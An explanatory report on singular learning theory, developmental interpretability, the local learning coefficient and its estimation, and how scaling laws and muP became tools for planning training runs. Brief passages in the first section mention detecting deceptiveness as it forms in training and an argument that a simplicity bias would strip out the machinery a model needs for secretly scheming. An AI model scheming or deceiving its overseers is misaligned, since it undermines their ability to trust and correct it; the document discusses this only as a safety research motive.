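# Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability as possible tools for training AI models

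## What are singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, and what could spill over from them?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of how models learn when many different settings of their internal numbers give the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe created SLT and proved its first main results in a 2009 book. Developmental interpretability, a research programme begun in 2023, uses SLT to study how structure forms inside a network during training. Its founders wanted to make AI safer, but their measurements describe training in general, and every company that trains models has commercial reasons to want a better description of training.

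### Loss landscapes and degeneracy

A neural network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. At the start of a training run, the weights are random and the output is useless. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss (the model's average prediction error), calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. It then repeats this step with the next batch, a great many times in a long run. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that developers can restart the run from there or examine the model at that stage of training.

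The loss landscape is a surface that shows the loss for every possible setting of the weights. For a network with two weights, one could build it out of clay. Each spot on the table would stand for a pair of weights, and the height of the clay would be the loss. Training moves downhill on this surface. Nobody can draw the landscape of a network with billions of weights, so the popular pictures of smooth basins show only a slice along two directions. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Embryology of AI*, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on SLT, called such pictures "maximally misleading" because a random slice will almost certainly miss the flat directions that matter most.

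Degeneracy means the presence of those flat directions. Near a trained solution, a neural network's loss landscape is much more like a canyon than a bowl. Every direction from the bottom of a bowl leads uphill, but a hiker can walk for miles along a canyon floor without climbing, even though the walls are only a few steps to the side. Similarly, many changes to the network's weights leave the loss unchanged.

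This can happen in a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by a weight *a* and the result by a weight *b*. If the right answer is always six times the input, the pair 2 and 3 solves the task perfectly, and so do 1 and 6, or 12 and one half. The solutions form a curve, and moving along it doesn't change the loss. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet conceded that degeneracy would be a boring technicality if it came only from scaling symmetries like this one. He is interested in degeneracy that differs from one part of the landscape to another because the network is solving the task in a different way there.

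The same small network can show a hint of that if we change the data so that the right answer is always zero. One weight must then be zero and the other can be anything, so the solutions form two straight lines that cross where both weights are zero. Mathematicians call such a crossing a singularity, and the loss is very flat around it. If both weights rise from zero to 0.1, the squared error for an input of 1 is only 0.0001. In a plain bowl of height *a*² + *b*², the same move raises the loss to 0.02. The network is the same in both tasks, so the change in the shape of the loss landscape comes from the data.

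### Fit against simplicity

SLT belongs to Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and revises those probabilities as data come in. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. How much of the posterior falls in a given region depends on how low the loss gets there and on the volume of settings there with nearly that loss. A broad, flat region with a slightly higher loss can therefore hold more probability than a narrow one with the lowest loss.

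Watanabe derived a formula for how the posterior trades off loss against complexity. The weight on loss grows in proportion to the number of training examples, while the weight on complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 therefore makes loss count a hundred times as much but complexity only twice as much. As the number of examples grows, the posterior moves from simple, rough solutions to complicated, accurate ones.

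Complexity in this formula is geometric. In older kinds of statistical model, it equals half the number of parameters. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains that in a singular model the parameter count doesn't determine complexity, and two solutions in the same network can differ widely in how complex they are. Complexity is instead given by the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights near a solution. A function that the network can implement with many neighbouring settings of its weights has a low LLC and is simple in SLT's sense.

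Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked the formula on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network has to represent six features in two dimensions, and its good solutions form regular polygons when drawn as arrows. The pentagon has a loss of about 0.069 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a lower loss, 0.048, but a higher LLC, 8.5. The formula predicted a move from pentagon to hexagon at roughly 600 training examples. When the team sampled from the posterior, they found the move between 600 and 700.

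*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this matters for safety. First, two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and then behave differently in situations the data did not cover. Second, even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, training can favour a simple shortcut that fits most of the examples over the intended solution until there is enough data. On The Cognitive Revolution, Murfet described an argument that a pull towards simplicity could instead help safety, because a model that does its task while secretly scheming needs extra machinery for the scheming, which that pull should remove. He thought the argument reasonable but imprecise, and advised against putting much confidence in it.

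### Two meanings of "phase transition"

All of this concerns the posterior, but nobody trains a large model by computing one. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, an introductory series of posts, gives this Bayesian setting as one reason AI researchers long paid the theory little attention. The gap between the Bayesian theory and actual training is clearest in the term "phase transition", which people in the field use for two different events.

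A Bayesian phase transition, such as the move from pentagon to hexagon, is a sudden shift of the posterior from one region of the landscape to another as the number of examples grows. It doesn't involve a training run. A dynamical phase transition happens within a single training run. The weights stay near one solution while the loss is flat, then move quickly to the neighbourhood of another, and the loss drops.

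Neither a Bayesian transition nor a dynamical one guarantees the other. Chen and colleagues never saw the pentagon turn into the hexagon during SGD, perhaps because a region of high loss separates them or because the move is too improbable at any one step. But they proposed that a dynamical transition usually has an underlying Bayesian one, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. In their toy network, the hypothesis was consistent with most of the transitions they observed, and the analysis was inconclusive for two.

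An experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite gives some support from a more realistic setting. Carroll and others trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer a linear rule from pairs of numbers. The transformers could use a general method or memorise the rules in the training set, and memorising gives a lower loss. Training runs first moved towards the general method, which had the lower estimated LLC, and only later towards memorisation, much as a posterior would with growing data. Murfet said in the podcast interview that some runs stayed with the simpler, general method for as long as the team kept training.

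Other researchers use the term "phase transition" more warily. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a warning from Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so the term, which comes from physics, is only a metaphor there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that a sharp change in test loss or accuracy does not imply that any individual component changed abruptly. A sudden change in the loss curve therefore tells researchers when to look, but may not tell them where in the model to look.

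### What the founders of developmental interpretability wanted

The programme came out of a two-week meeting in June 2023 on SLT and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Lin (2023) announced the meeting and presented Watanabe's theory as a promising approach to that problem. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and a fourth author (2023) set out the plan on 12 July in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*.

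Most interpretability research studies a finished network to find out how it works. Developmental interpretability is a proposal to study the network as it trains, explaining one phase transition at a time. A network can have billions of weights and take an enormous number of steps to train, but if its important structures form in a manageable number of transitions, its training history may be easier to understand than the finished network.

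The modest safety aim was to detect when a structural change happens, trace it to a subset of the weights, and relate it to the rest of the network, so that people testing the model would know when and where to look. Ideally, developers would step in before a model formed misaligned values or dangerous capabilities such as deceptiveness, or stop the training run when they saw the change begin.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists several ways this could fail. Transitions might account for only a small fraction of what a network learns, or occur so often that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest. Each might involve most of the network, so that studying it would be no easier than studying the whole network. The structures researchers find might also never add up to an account of the whole model. The paper also calls it a conjecture that the sudden changes seen in training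 are mostly phase transitions in SLT's sense. About two years later, Murfet had lowered his expectations for the loss curves of large models, telling The Cognitive Revolution that nobody expects to see hundreds of clear steps in them. If the transitions exist, they are hidden in a process that looks smooth, and finding them takes more sensitive measures than the loss.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) surveys several attempts at a general mechanics of learning. It includes developmental interpretability among them and describes it as pursuing the same goal with different tools. Because this goal is broader than catching deception, the work could have spillover.

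### Spillover: gauges, forecasts and levers

Spillover is the use of a method built for safety or scientific understanding to make models cheaper to train or more capable. The founders' comparisons suggest why it might happen here. Jesse Hoogland likens present-day training to alchemy, with the whole internet thrown into a cauldron, and hopes for something closer to industrial chemistry, where the manufacturer knows which reagents to add, in what concentration and when. A manufacturer with that much control can make a safer product, and can also make more of it for less money. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) makes the comparison with steam engines, whose builders needed a science of heat to prevent disasters. Engineers also used that science to get more work out of a ton of coal.

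The size of the possible spillover depends on what a tool does. A *gauge* measures the state of a run without changing it. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the LLC as a gauge in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They estimated it at checkpoints of a language model with about 3 million weights and used the resulting curve to divide training into stages. A gauge saves money only if someone acts on the reading, for instance by stopping a run that has gone wrong. Gauges can still be relevant to everyday engineering. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates (the size of each step) and batch sizes, most of the training losses fell to nearly zero and so didn't distinguish the runs. The LLC still differed between runs, with larger steps and smaller batches giving lower values and better accuracy on new images.

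A *forecast* lets a developer predict what a training run will produce before paying for it, which is more valuable the more expensive the run is. The standard example is scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, amount of data and compute. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare them to the reaction kinetics of a chemical plant. The muP rule also helps with planning, since it lets developers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

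A *lever* is a tool for changing the model that training produces. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used SLT to reweight the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a model that scores answers and helps to train other models, so that it relied less on length and formatting. They specified the change they wanted as a shift in the losses on parts of a benchmark, and they point out that the same method applies to any bias a benchmark can measure. The math doesn't restrict the benchmark to safety, so a developer could use a test of programming skill instead, though it would take experiments to find out whether this makes the model better at programming.

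Success at one of these jobs is only weak evidence of success at the others. A thermometer can detect a fever but can't predict or treat one. Similarly, the LLC could turn out to be an excellent measure that no one can use to plan a training run.

SLT and developmental interpretability could spill over into ordinary AI development if they help measure, predict or control training well enough that the people who run it adopt them to cut costs or improve performance, as they did with scaling laws and muP. Adoption could help or harm safety. A tool meant to catch a dangerous capability as it forms has to operate during the training run, and companies are more likely to install one that also pays for itself. But a tool that makes training cheaper or models stronger could also speed up the arrival of the systems its inventors worry about, perhaps before anyone knows how to make them safe.

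The question has become more pressing with new funding for Resolution, a nonprofit alignment organisation launched in 2026 whose founders include Murfet and Hoogland. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the philanthropic funder has committed $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs. SLT is one of several lines of research there. In the launch announcement, the founders wrote that SLT might show when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour most, but not what that behaviour should be, which they look to other research to determine. A company could use the same knowledge of when to intervene to make a model more capable.

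## How did scaling laws and muP become tools for planning training runs?

Before an expensive training run, a developer has to decide how large a model to train, how much data to use, and what settings to train with. Even a rich company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so developers use scaling laws and muP to make these decisions from experiments on small models. Researchers found scaling laws by fitting curves to the results of training runs, with little theory to guide them. muP came out of a series of mathematical papers about very wide networks.

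### From learning curves to scaling laws

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, measured how model error falls as training data grows. The team took subsets of large training sets, starting at about 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling each time, and looked for the best model at each size. They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time. In all four areas the error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data multiplied the error by the same factor. Earlier theory had mostly predicted that a doubling would cut the error by about 30% or 50%. The measured cuts were between 5% and 22%, and nobody could explain them. Better model designs lowered the error at every data size but didn't make it fall faster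 as data grew.

The team had practical uses in mind for the curve. A model that deviates from it probably has a bug, and a company can use it to work out whether more data is worth collecting.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, extended the idea to model size and compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (word fragments). With enough data, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by 5%. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth 40-fold had only a slight effect on the loss. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its molecules, and hoped that someone would find the underlying theory.

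Their most consequential result was about how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. Their fit implied that ten times the compute was best spent on a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any previous language model of its type (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Several founders of the AI company Anthropic had worked on both projects, and Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes the effort to train GPT-3 as "justified in part by these results".

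### Splitting a compute budget

Other developers followed the same advice. By early 2022 they were training most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked whether this was sensible by training over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They described the final loss *L* with a formula:

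*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training data. The team found *A*, *B*, *E* and the two exponents by fitting the formula to their runs.

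With a fixed amount of compute, reducing one penalty increases the other. Kaplan and colleagues had worked out that each token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) in the forward pass through the network, and about four more in the backward pass, which calculates the change to each weight. Training therefore takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so a developer who doubles the size of the model can train it on only half as many tokens. The loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would help as much as 1% more data.

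Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this point from the formula, from the training curves of models of fixed size, and by comparing models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets. All three methods implied that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about three times as large. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

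Suppose a developer can use 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train a model. If *D* is 20*N*, then 6*ND* is 120*N*². Dividing the number of operations by 120 and taking the square root gives 70 billion parameters, and 20 times that is 1.4 trillion tokens. The AI company DeepMind had used almost exactly that many operations to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla was also four times smaller, so it needed much less compute to run.

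Two features of the earlier experiments may explain why their advice was so far off. Developers lower the learning rate gradually over a run, on a schedule that should finish when the run does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models and took some of their losses from partway through. A model halfway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule was meant to end there, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this helped tilt the estimates towards larger models. Many of the earlier models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly as models grow. By the new estimates, a model the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on around 4 trillion tokens, over ten times as many as GPT-3 was.

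The correction also has weaknesses. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none in between. Their formula-based method put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a suspiciously narrow range for a few hundred runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which reconstructed part of their data and tried to replicate the result, challenged the method's confidence intervals. The practical advice is more reliable than this precise estimate, since the other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49.

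### How developers use the forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the clearest account of a company relying on a scaling law. OpenAI could not tune a model as large as GPT-4 by repeated trials, so it built a training system that would behave predictably as models grew. It fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with thousands of times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after the main run began, the team extrapolated from this curve and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, without using any results from the run. They also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of the problems in a set of programming exercises, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

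A loss forecast doesn't predict everything a model will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) give the example of three-digit addition in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full model got 80%, even though the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. They point out that harmful abilities could appear just as abruptly.

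Even so, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic thought that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. They wrote that, besides setting a budget, developers can use the laws to check whether a new design still helps at larger sizes, look for bugs when a big model does no better than a small one, and compare models of different sizes fairly. A forecast can also show that a project isn't worth paying for. For example, they extrapolated the performance of language models at recommending films and found that matching the best specialised system would take about 800 trillion parameters.

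In 2026 developers still use scaling laws, but many deliberately ignore the 20-token rule. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the rule gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, but a company also has to pay to run the model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Running Chinchilla would therefore have used as much compute as training it after 4.2 trillion tokens. A company that expects more use than that may do better to train a smaller model for longer. Developers can still use the loss formula to help make this decision, by adding the compute for running the model to the compute for training it and finding the new optimum.

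Scaling laws are also used outside language modeling. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), for example, applies them to models trained on records of what users do.

OpenAI wants to improve such forecasts partly for safety, so that developers can prepare for a capability before a model has it. A method for planning training can therefore become useful for safety, whereas SLT might start as a safety tool and become useful for training.

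### Why the best learning rate changes with width

Developers can use scaling laws to choose a model's size, but not its learning rate. If the rate is too low, the run wastes compute, and if it is too high, training can break down completely. The best rate also changes with the network's width, which is the number of units in each layer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained small image classifiers of different widths and found that the best learning rate shifted by a factor of about ten between width 256 and width 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest.

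A wider version of the two-weight network from the previous section shows the cause. The original network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. The wider one adds up the outputs of *n* copies. In the standard setup, the weights start at random values, with each *a* around 1 in size and each *b* around 1/√*n*. Some copies give positive outputs and others negative ones, so they partly cancel and the total starts at a reasonable size.

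The first training step changes each *b* in proportion to the *a* in the same copy. Each change shifts the output by an amount proportional to *a*², which is never negative, so the shifts are all in the same direction and their total grows with *n*. With the same learning rate, the output of a network of width 8,192 changes 32 times as much as that of a network of width 256.

Dividing the learning rate by *n* would fix this, but the first layer of a very wide network would then barely learn. The same step also moves each *a* in proportion to its *b*. Because the *b*s are small, the total effect of these moves is about the same at every width, and dividing it by a large *n* would leave almost nothing. No single learning rate works well for both layers, and the best compromise depends on the width.

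muP solves the problem by scaling each kind of layer separately. In this example, it starts each *b* at around 1/*n*, divides the learning rate for the *b*s by *n* and multiplies the rate for the *a*s by *n*. Both layers then change the output by a similar amount at any width. The details differ for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent for training language models. There, a developer who makes the network four times as wide cuts the learning rate of the hidden layers to a quarter. The developer searches for one good base rate on a small model, and the rule converts it for the large one.

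Yang and colleagues tested muP on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They reduced its width from 4,096 to 256 to make a proxy model with about 40 million parameters, searched for good settings on the proxy, and copied them to the full model. The search used 7% as much compute as training the full model. The full model trained with these settings beat the published 6.7-billion-parameter model and roughly matched one twice its size.

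That comparison somewhat overstates muP's benefit. The team retrained the original model as a baseline, but later found that they had mistakenly given it a different form of attention from the muP model. They had also trained the muP model at higher numerical precision to keep training stable. Either difference could account for part of the gain.

A smaller experiment on translation made a cleaner comparison, giving each method the same compute for tuning and repeating the whole search 25 times. Each search had enough compute for 5 attempts on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. With muP, settings tuned on the narrow version gave the full model a median translation score of 35.33, against 35.00 for direct tuning. Training failed when the settings were copied without muP. The improvement was slight, but the method matters most for models so large that even five attempts would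 take too much compute.

Yang and colleagues openly aimed to build a practical tool. They listed its benefits as better performance, faster tuning, settings that work for a whole family of models, fuller use of computing clusters, and an easier move from small experiments to large runs. They released a software package and presented the work as the first major practical application of their earlier theory.

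### Where muP stands in 2026

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes extensive use of muP in ordinary "dense" models. The use of muP in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, is more experimental. The leading companies' practices are less clear. The GPT-4 report lists *Tensor Programs V* in its references, and five of that paper's authors worked on GPT-4, some leading its optimization work. But OpenAI withheld the training method and did not say whether it used muP.

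Applying muP to a new network architecture can require new mathematics. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) extended muP to mixture-of-experts models. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, extended it to grouped-query attention, a variant of the attention mechanism in transformers. They write that muP greatly reduces the compute needed for tuning but can be hard to derive for a new architecture.

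Yang and colleagues warned that muP does not reliably transfer weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, from small models to large ones. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, recent research finds that muP helps mainly early in training unless developers also adjust the weight decay. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) tests learning-rate transfer in mixture-of-experts models and explains that this matters because developers can typically train a frontier model only once.

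The results on user behaviour are less encouraging. Across models with about 10 million to 500 million parameters, muP made the best learning rate easier to predict, keeping it within a factor of 2, compared with a factor of 5 for the default setup. But the muP models had a higher loss than the default models at every size.

Developers relied on learning rate transfer before it was formally proved, and the theory still lags behind the practice. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths to a 2026 paper by Hayou, but the proof covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than language models.

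### Five tests for a training tool

This history suggests five tests for any theory that might become a tool for planning training. The tests are based on two successes, so a useful method might fail one of them, and passing all five wouldn't guarantee adoption.

1. It is cheap to measure on small models. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at fixed budgets, the largest budget was about half a percent of Gopher's.

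2. The result transfers to large models. The advice from Kaplan and colleagues fitted their own runs well and still misled developers at larger scales. For muP, the small model must be big enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, though its performance is far worse. Yang and colleagues could not explain why such a convenient size exists.

3. It outputs a setting that someone can change. Hestness and colleagues measured the steepness of their learning curves carefully, but none of the improved designs they tried changed it. The later work gave developers a parameter count, a token count and a learning rate, which they can type into a configuration file.

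4. The saving exceeds the cost of measuring. A search that costs 7% of a training run pays for itself if it prevents one failed run in ten. It is a better bargain still if the developer reuses the settings for a whole family of models.

5. It improves something developers already optimise. Companies wanted a lower loss for their money long before anyone offered them a formula, so neither method required them to adopt a new goal. A tool from SLT that made models safer but no better or cheaper would be harder to sell.

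## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and how is it estimated?

To pass any of these tests, a tool from SLT first needs a measurement that developers can trust. The theory's basic measurement, the LLC, is defined exactly, but nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic network. Researchers instead estimate it by making small random changes to a trained network's weights and recording how much the loss rises.

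### Counting the weights that are almost as good

Suppose training has brought a network to a local minimum of its loss. The nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of that minimum fill a volume, which shrinks as ε gets smaller. The LLC, written λ, describes how fast it shrinks. For small ε, the volume is roughly proportional to ε raised to the power λ. Making ε 100 times smaller leaves a hundredth of the volume if λ is 1, and a tenth if λ is ½. Lau and colleagues also describe λ in terms of information, as about the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when halving an error that is already small.

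We can work out λ by hand for a landscape with only two weights, *u* and *v*. If the loss is *u*² + *v*², the landscape is a round bowl. The settings within the tolerance form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ is 1.

If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², only the sum of the weights matters, and the loss is zero along the line *v* = −*u*. The good settings form a strip along that line. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length stays the same, so the LLC is ½.

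If the loss is *u*²*v*², the landscape belongs to the two-weight network from the first section whose right answer is always zero. The good settings form a cross that is thickest around the centre. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, their area is 4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The √ε makes λ equal to ½, as in the canyon, but the logarithm slows the shrinking. When the tolerance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the area of the cross falls by a factor of about 6 and that of the canyon by a factor of about 10. The full formula for the volume includes this correction:

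*V*(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

The number *m*, called the multiplicity, is 1 for the bowl and the canyon and 2 for the cross.

In the bowl and the canyon, the LLC is half the number of directions the data determine. Counting directions also explains the LLCs of the polygons in the first section. As Chen and colleagues point out, turning the pentagon into the hexagon fixes three more parameters, which raises the LLC by 1½. But counting directions doesn't always give the right LLC. A loss of *u*²*v*⁴ has an LLC of only ¼, because the loss rises slowly as *v* moves away from zero.

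Older measures of flatness have a well-known flaw because they use the curvature of the landscape. Scaling symmetries, such as replacing the weights 2 and 3 with 1 and 6 in the first section's network, change the curvature even though the network computes the same function. They don't change the LLC, because stretching the landscape multiplies the volumes by a limited factor without changing the exponent.

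The LLC measures how hard a function is for a particular model to implement, which may differ from how simple the function is. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight *w*. Its output is *w*⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − *w*⁸) times a random lookup table. At *w* = 1 it computes the simple function, with an LLC of ½. At *w* = 0 it computes the lookup table, with an LLC of only 1/16, because the output barely changes as *w* moves away from 0 (at *w* = 0.5, *w*⁸ is still only 0.004). Lau and colleagues therefore agree with a critic, Joar Skalse, that a bias towards low LLC can't by itself explain why neural networks learn simple functions. They suspect that low LLC and simple functions go together in real networks, where the weights act more like source code than like tuning knobs, but nobody has proved it. The argument that a pull towards simplicity would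 remove the machinery for scheming depends on something like this being true.

### When a simpler solution wins

Watanabe's trade-off between loss and complexity follows from these volumes. Let *n* be the number of training examples and *L* the average loss at the bottom of a region. A Bayesian learner weights each setting by *e* to the power of −*n* times its loss, so settings that exceed the minimum by much more than 1/*n* hardly count. The region's total weight is then roughly *e*^(−*nL*) times the volume within a tolerance of 1/*n*, which is proportional to *n*^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

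*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability.

For example, suppose a network can solve a task in a simple way or a complicated way. The simple solution has an LLC that is lower by 50, but its loss is higher by 0.001 per example. With 100,000 examples, the extra loss adds 100 to its free energy, and the lower LLC subtracts 50 × log(100,000), or about 576, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours the simple solution. With a million examples, the extra loss adds 1,000 and the lower LLC subtracts about 691, so the posterior favours the complicated solution. The two solutions have equal free energy at about 670,000 examples. The switch is abrupt, since another 5,000 examples shift the odds towards the complicated solution by a factor of about 100.

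The formula is accurate only for large *n*, and this calculation drops smaller terms that could move the switching point. Finding λ is also a problem for real networks.

The LLC also affects performance on new data. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) cites Watanabe's proof that a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new examples exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/*n*, where λ is the learning coefficient and *n* is the number of training examples. In older statistical models, the excess is half the number of parameters divided by *n*. A network with more weights than examples would perform very badly on new data if its excess loss were that large.

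### How the estimator works

Mathematicians can find λ exactly by changing coordinates until the landscape near a solution becomes a product of powers, like *u*²*v*⁴. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that does this for any polynomial in two weights. For networks with millions of weights, researchers use the estimator that Lau and colleagues published at the AISTATS conference in 2025.

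1. Take the trained weights, *w*₀, and record their loss.

2. Define a local posterior around them. The probability of a setting *w* is proportional to exp(−*n*β*L*(*w*) − ½γ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²). The first term favours low loss. The second acts like a spring that ties the weights to *w*₀.

3. Draw samples from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step is a small SGD step plus the pull of the spring and some random noise in every weight.

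4. Average the loss over the samples, subtract the loss at *w*₀, and multiply by *n*β. The result is the estimated LLC.

The last step works because, as in the physics of heat, random jostling in a bowl raises the average loss by 1/(2*n*β) for each direction. The rise is the same in steep and shallow directions because the weights move less in steep ones. Multiplying by *n*β gives ½ for each of these directions, and flat directions add nothing. With a million examples and the usual setting of β, *n*β is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 means an LLC of about 720.

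Lau and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier with 1.9 million weights and estimated an LLC of about 1,000. If the data had determined every weight, the LLC would have been over 900,000. The estimates varied little across 80 training runs that differed only in their random choices.

### Settings and cost

The user has to choose several settings, including the *inverse temperature* β, which controls how heavily the sampling is weighted toward parameters with low loss. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log *n* because Watanabe proved that this makes the estimate right on average as *n* grows, provided the samples come from the posterior.

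The *localization strength* γ is the stiffness of the spring. If it is too low, the weights can drift to another solution, and if it is too high, the estimate depends more on the spring than on the loss landscape.

Lau and colleagues consider the *step size* the most important setting. With very small steps, the weights don't spread out far enough in the time available, and the estimate comes out too low. With large steps, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the calculation blow up. As a check, they borrow a formula from an older sampling method that would reject inaccurate steps, and aim for an acceptance rate between 90% and 95%. (Their appendix tells readers to increase the step size if the rate is too low, which must be a slip, since larger steps cause the errors.)

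A *chain* is one run of the sampler starting from the trained weights, and a *draw* is one sample from that run. More draws reduce the random error, and several chains show whether independent runs agree. The early draws in each chain are useless because the weights are still spreading out from where they started, so Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% in their main experiments.

Each SGLD step takes about as much compute as a training step with the same batch size, so the compute needed for an estimate depends mainly on the number of steps. In one image experiment, training took 30,000 steps with 512 images per step, and each LLC estimate took 3,000 steps with 2,048 images per step. A single estimate processed 40% as many images as the whole training run, and the roughly 30 estimates made during training processed about 12 times as many. The ratio of sampling to training was probably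 much lower for a small language model, where the team used 20 chains of 200 draws after 50,000 training steps. Large models have longer training runs, but they are also harder to sample from. Lau and colleagues needed smaller steps for larger networks, and they raised the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000 to compensate.

Finding good sampler settings takes extra computation. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that trying 25 combinations on a tiny network and then making the estimate took 453 seconds and gave 116.7 ± 2.2. Fixed settings failed to transfer to a variant of the network, where the estimate was 157 ± 57. Lau and colleagues suggest that muP, a method for planning training, might let the sampler's settings transfer between models of different sizes, which would reduce the computation this safety measurement needs.

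### Where the estimates go wrong

The true LLC is never negative, but estimates sometimes are, because the sampler can find weights with a lower loss than the weights it started from. Chen and colleagues got negative values at some of the most degenerate solutions of their toy network, though the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. In the image experiments, Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and failed chains by hand, which they considered too rare to affect the curves.

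Checkpoints from the middle of training are especially prone to this problem because the network is usually still moving downhill. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out what happens on a perfectly straight slope. The weights slide down until the spring stops them, and the estimate is negative by an amount that grows with the square of the steepness. This amount also depends on the spring's stiffness, so the estimate at such a checkpoint partly reflects the user's chosen settings.

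Cai instead measures how much the loss varies between samples, which requires no starting loss to subtract. Where the loss surface is bowl-shaped, this gives the same answer as the usual method. On a straight slope, the error is as large as the usual method's but positive, which makes it harder to notice. The variation also includes noise from evaluating the loss on small batches. When Cai trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, this noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the measured variation at one checkpoint. The corrected measurement fell and then rose again during training, whereas the uncorrected one kept falling late in the run.

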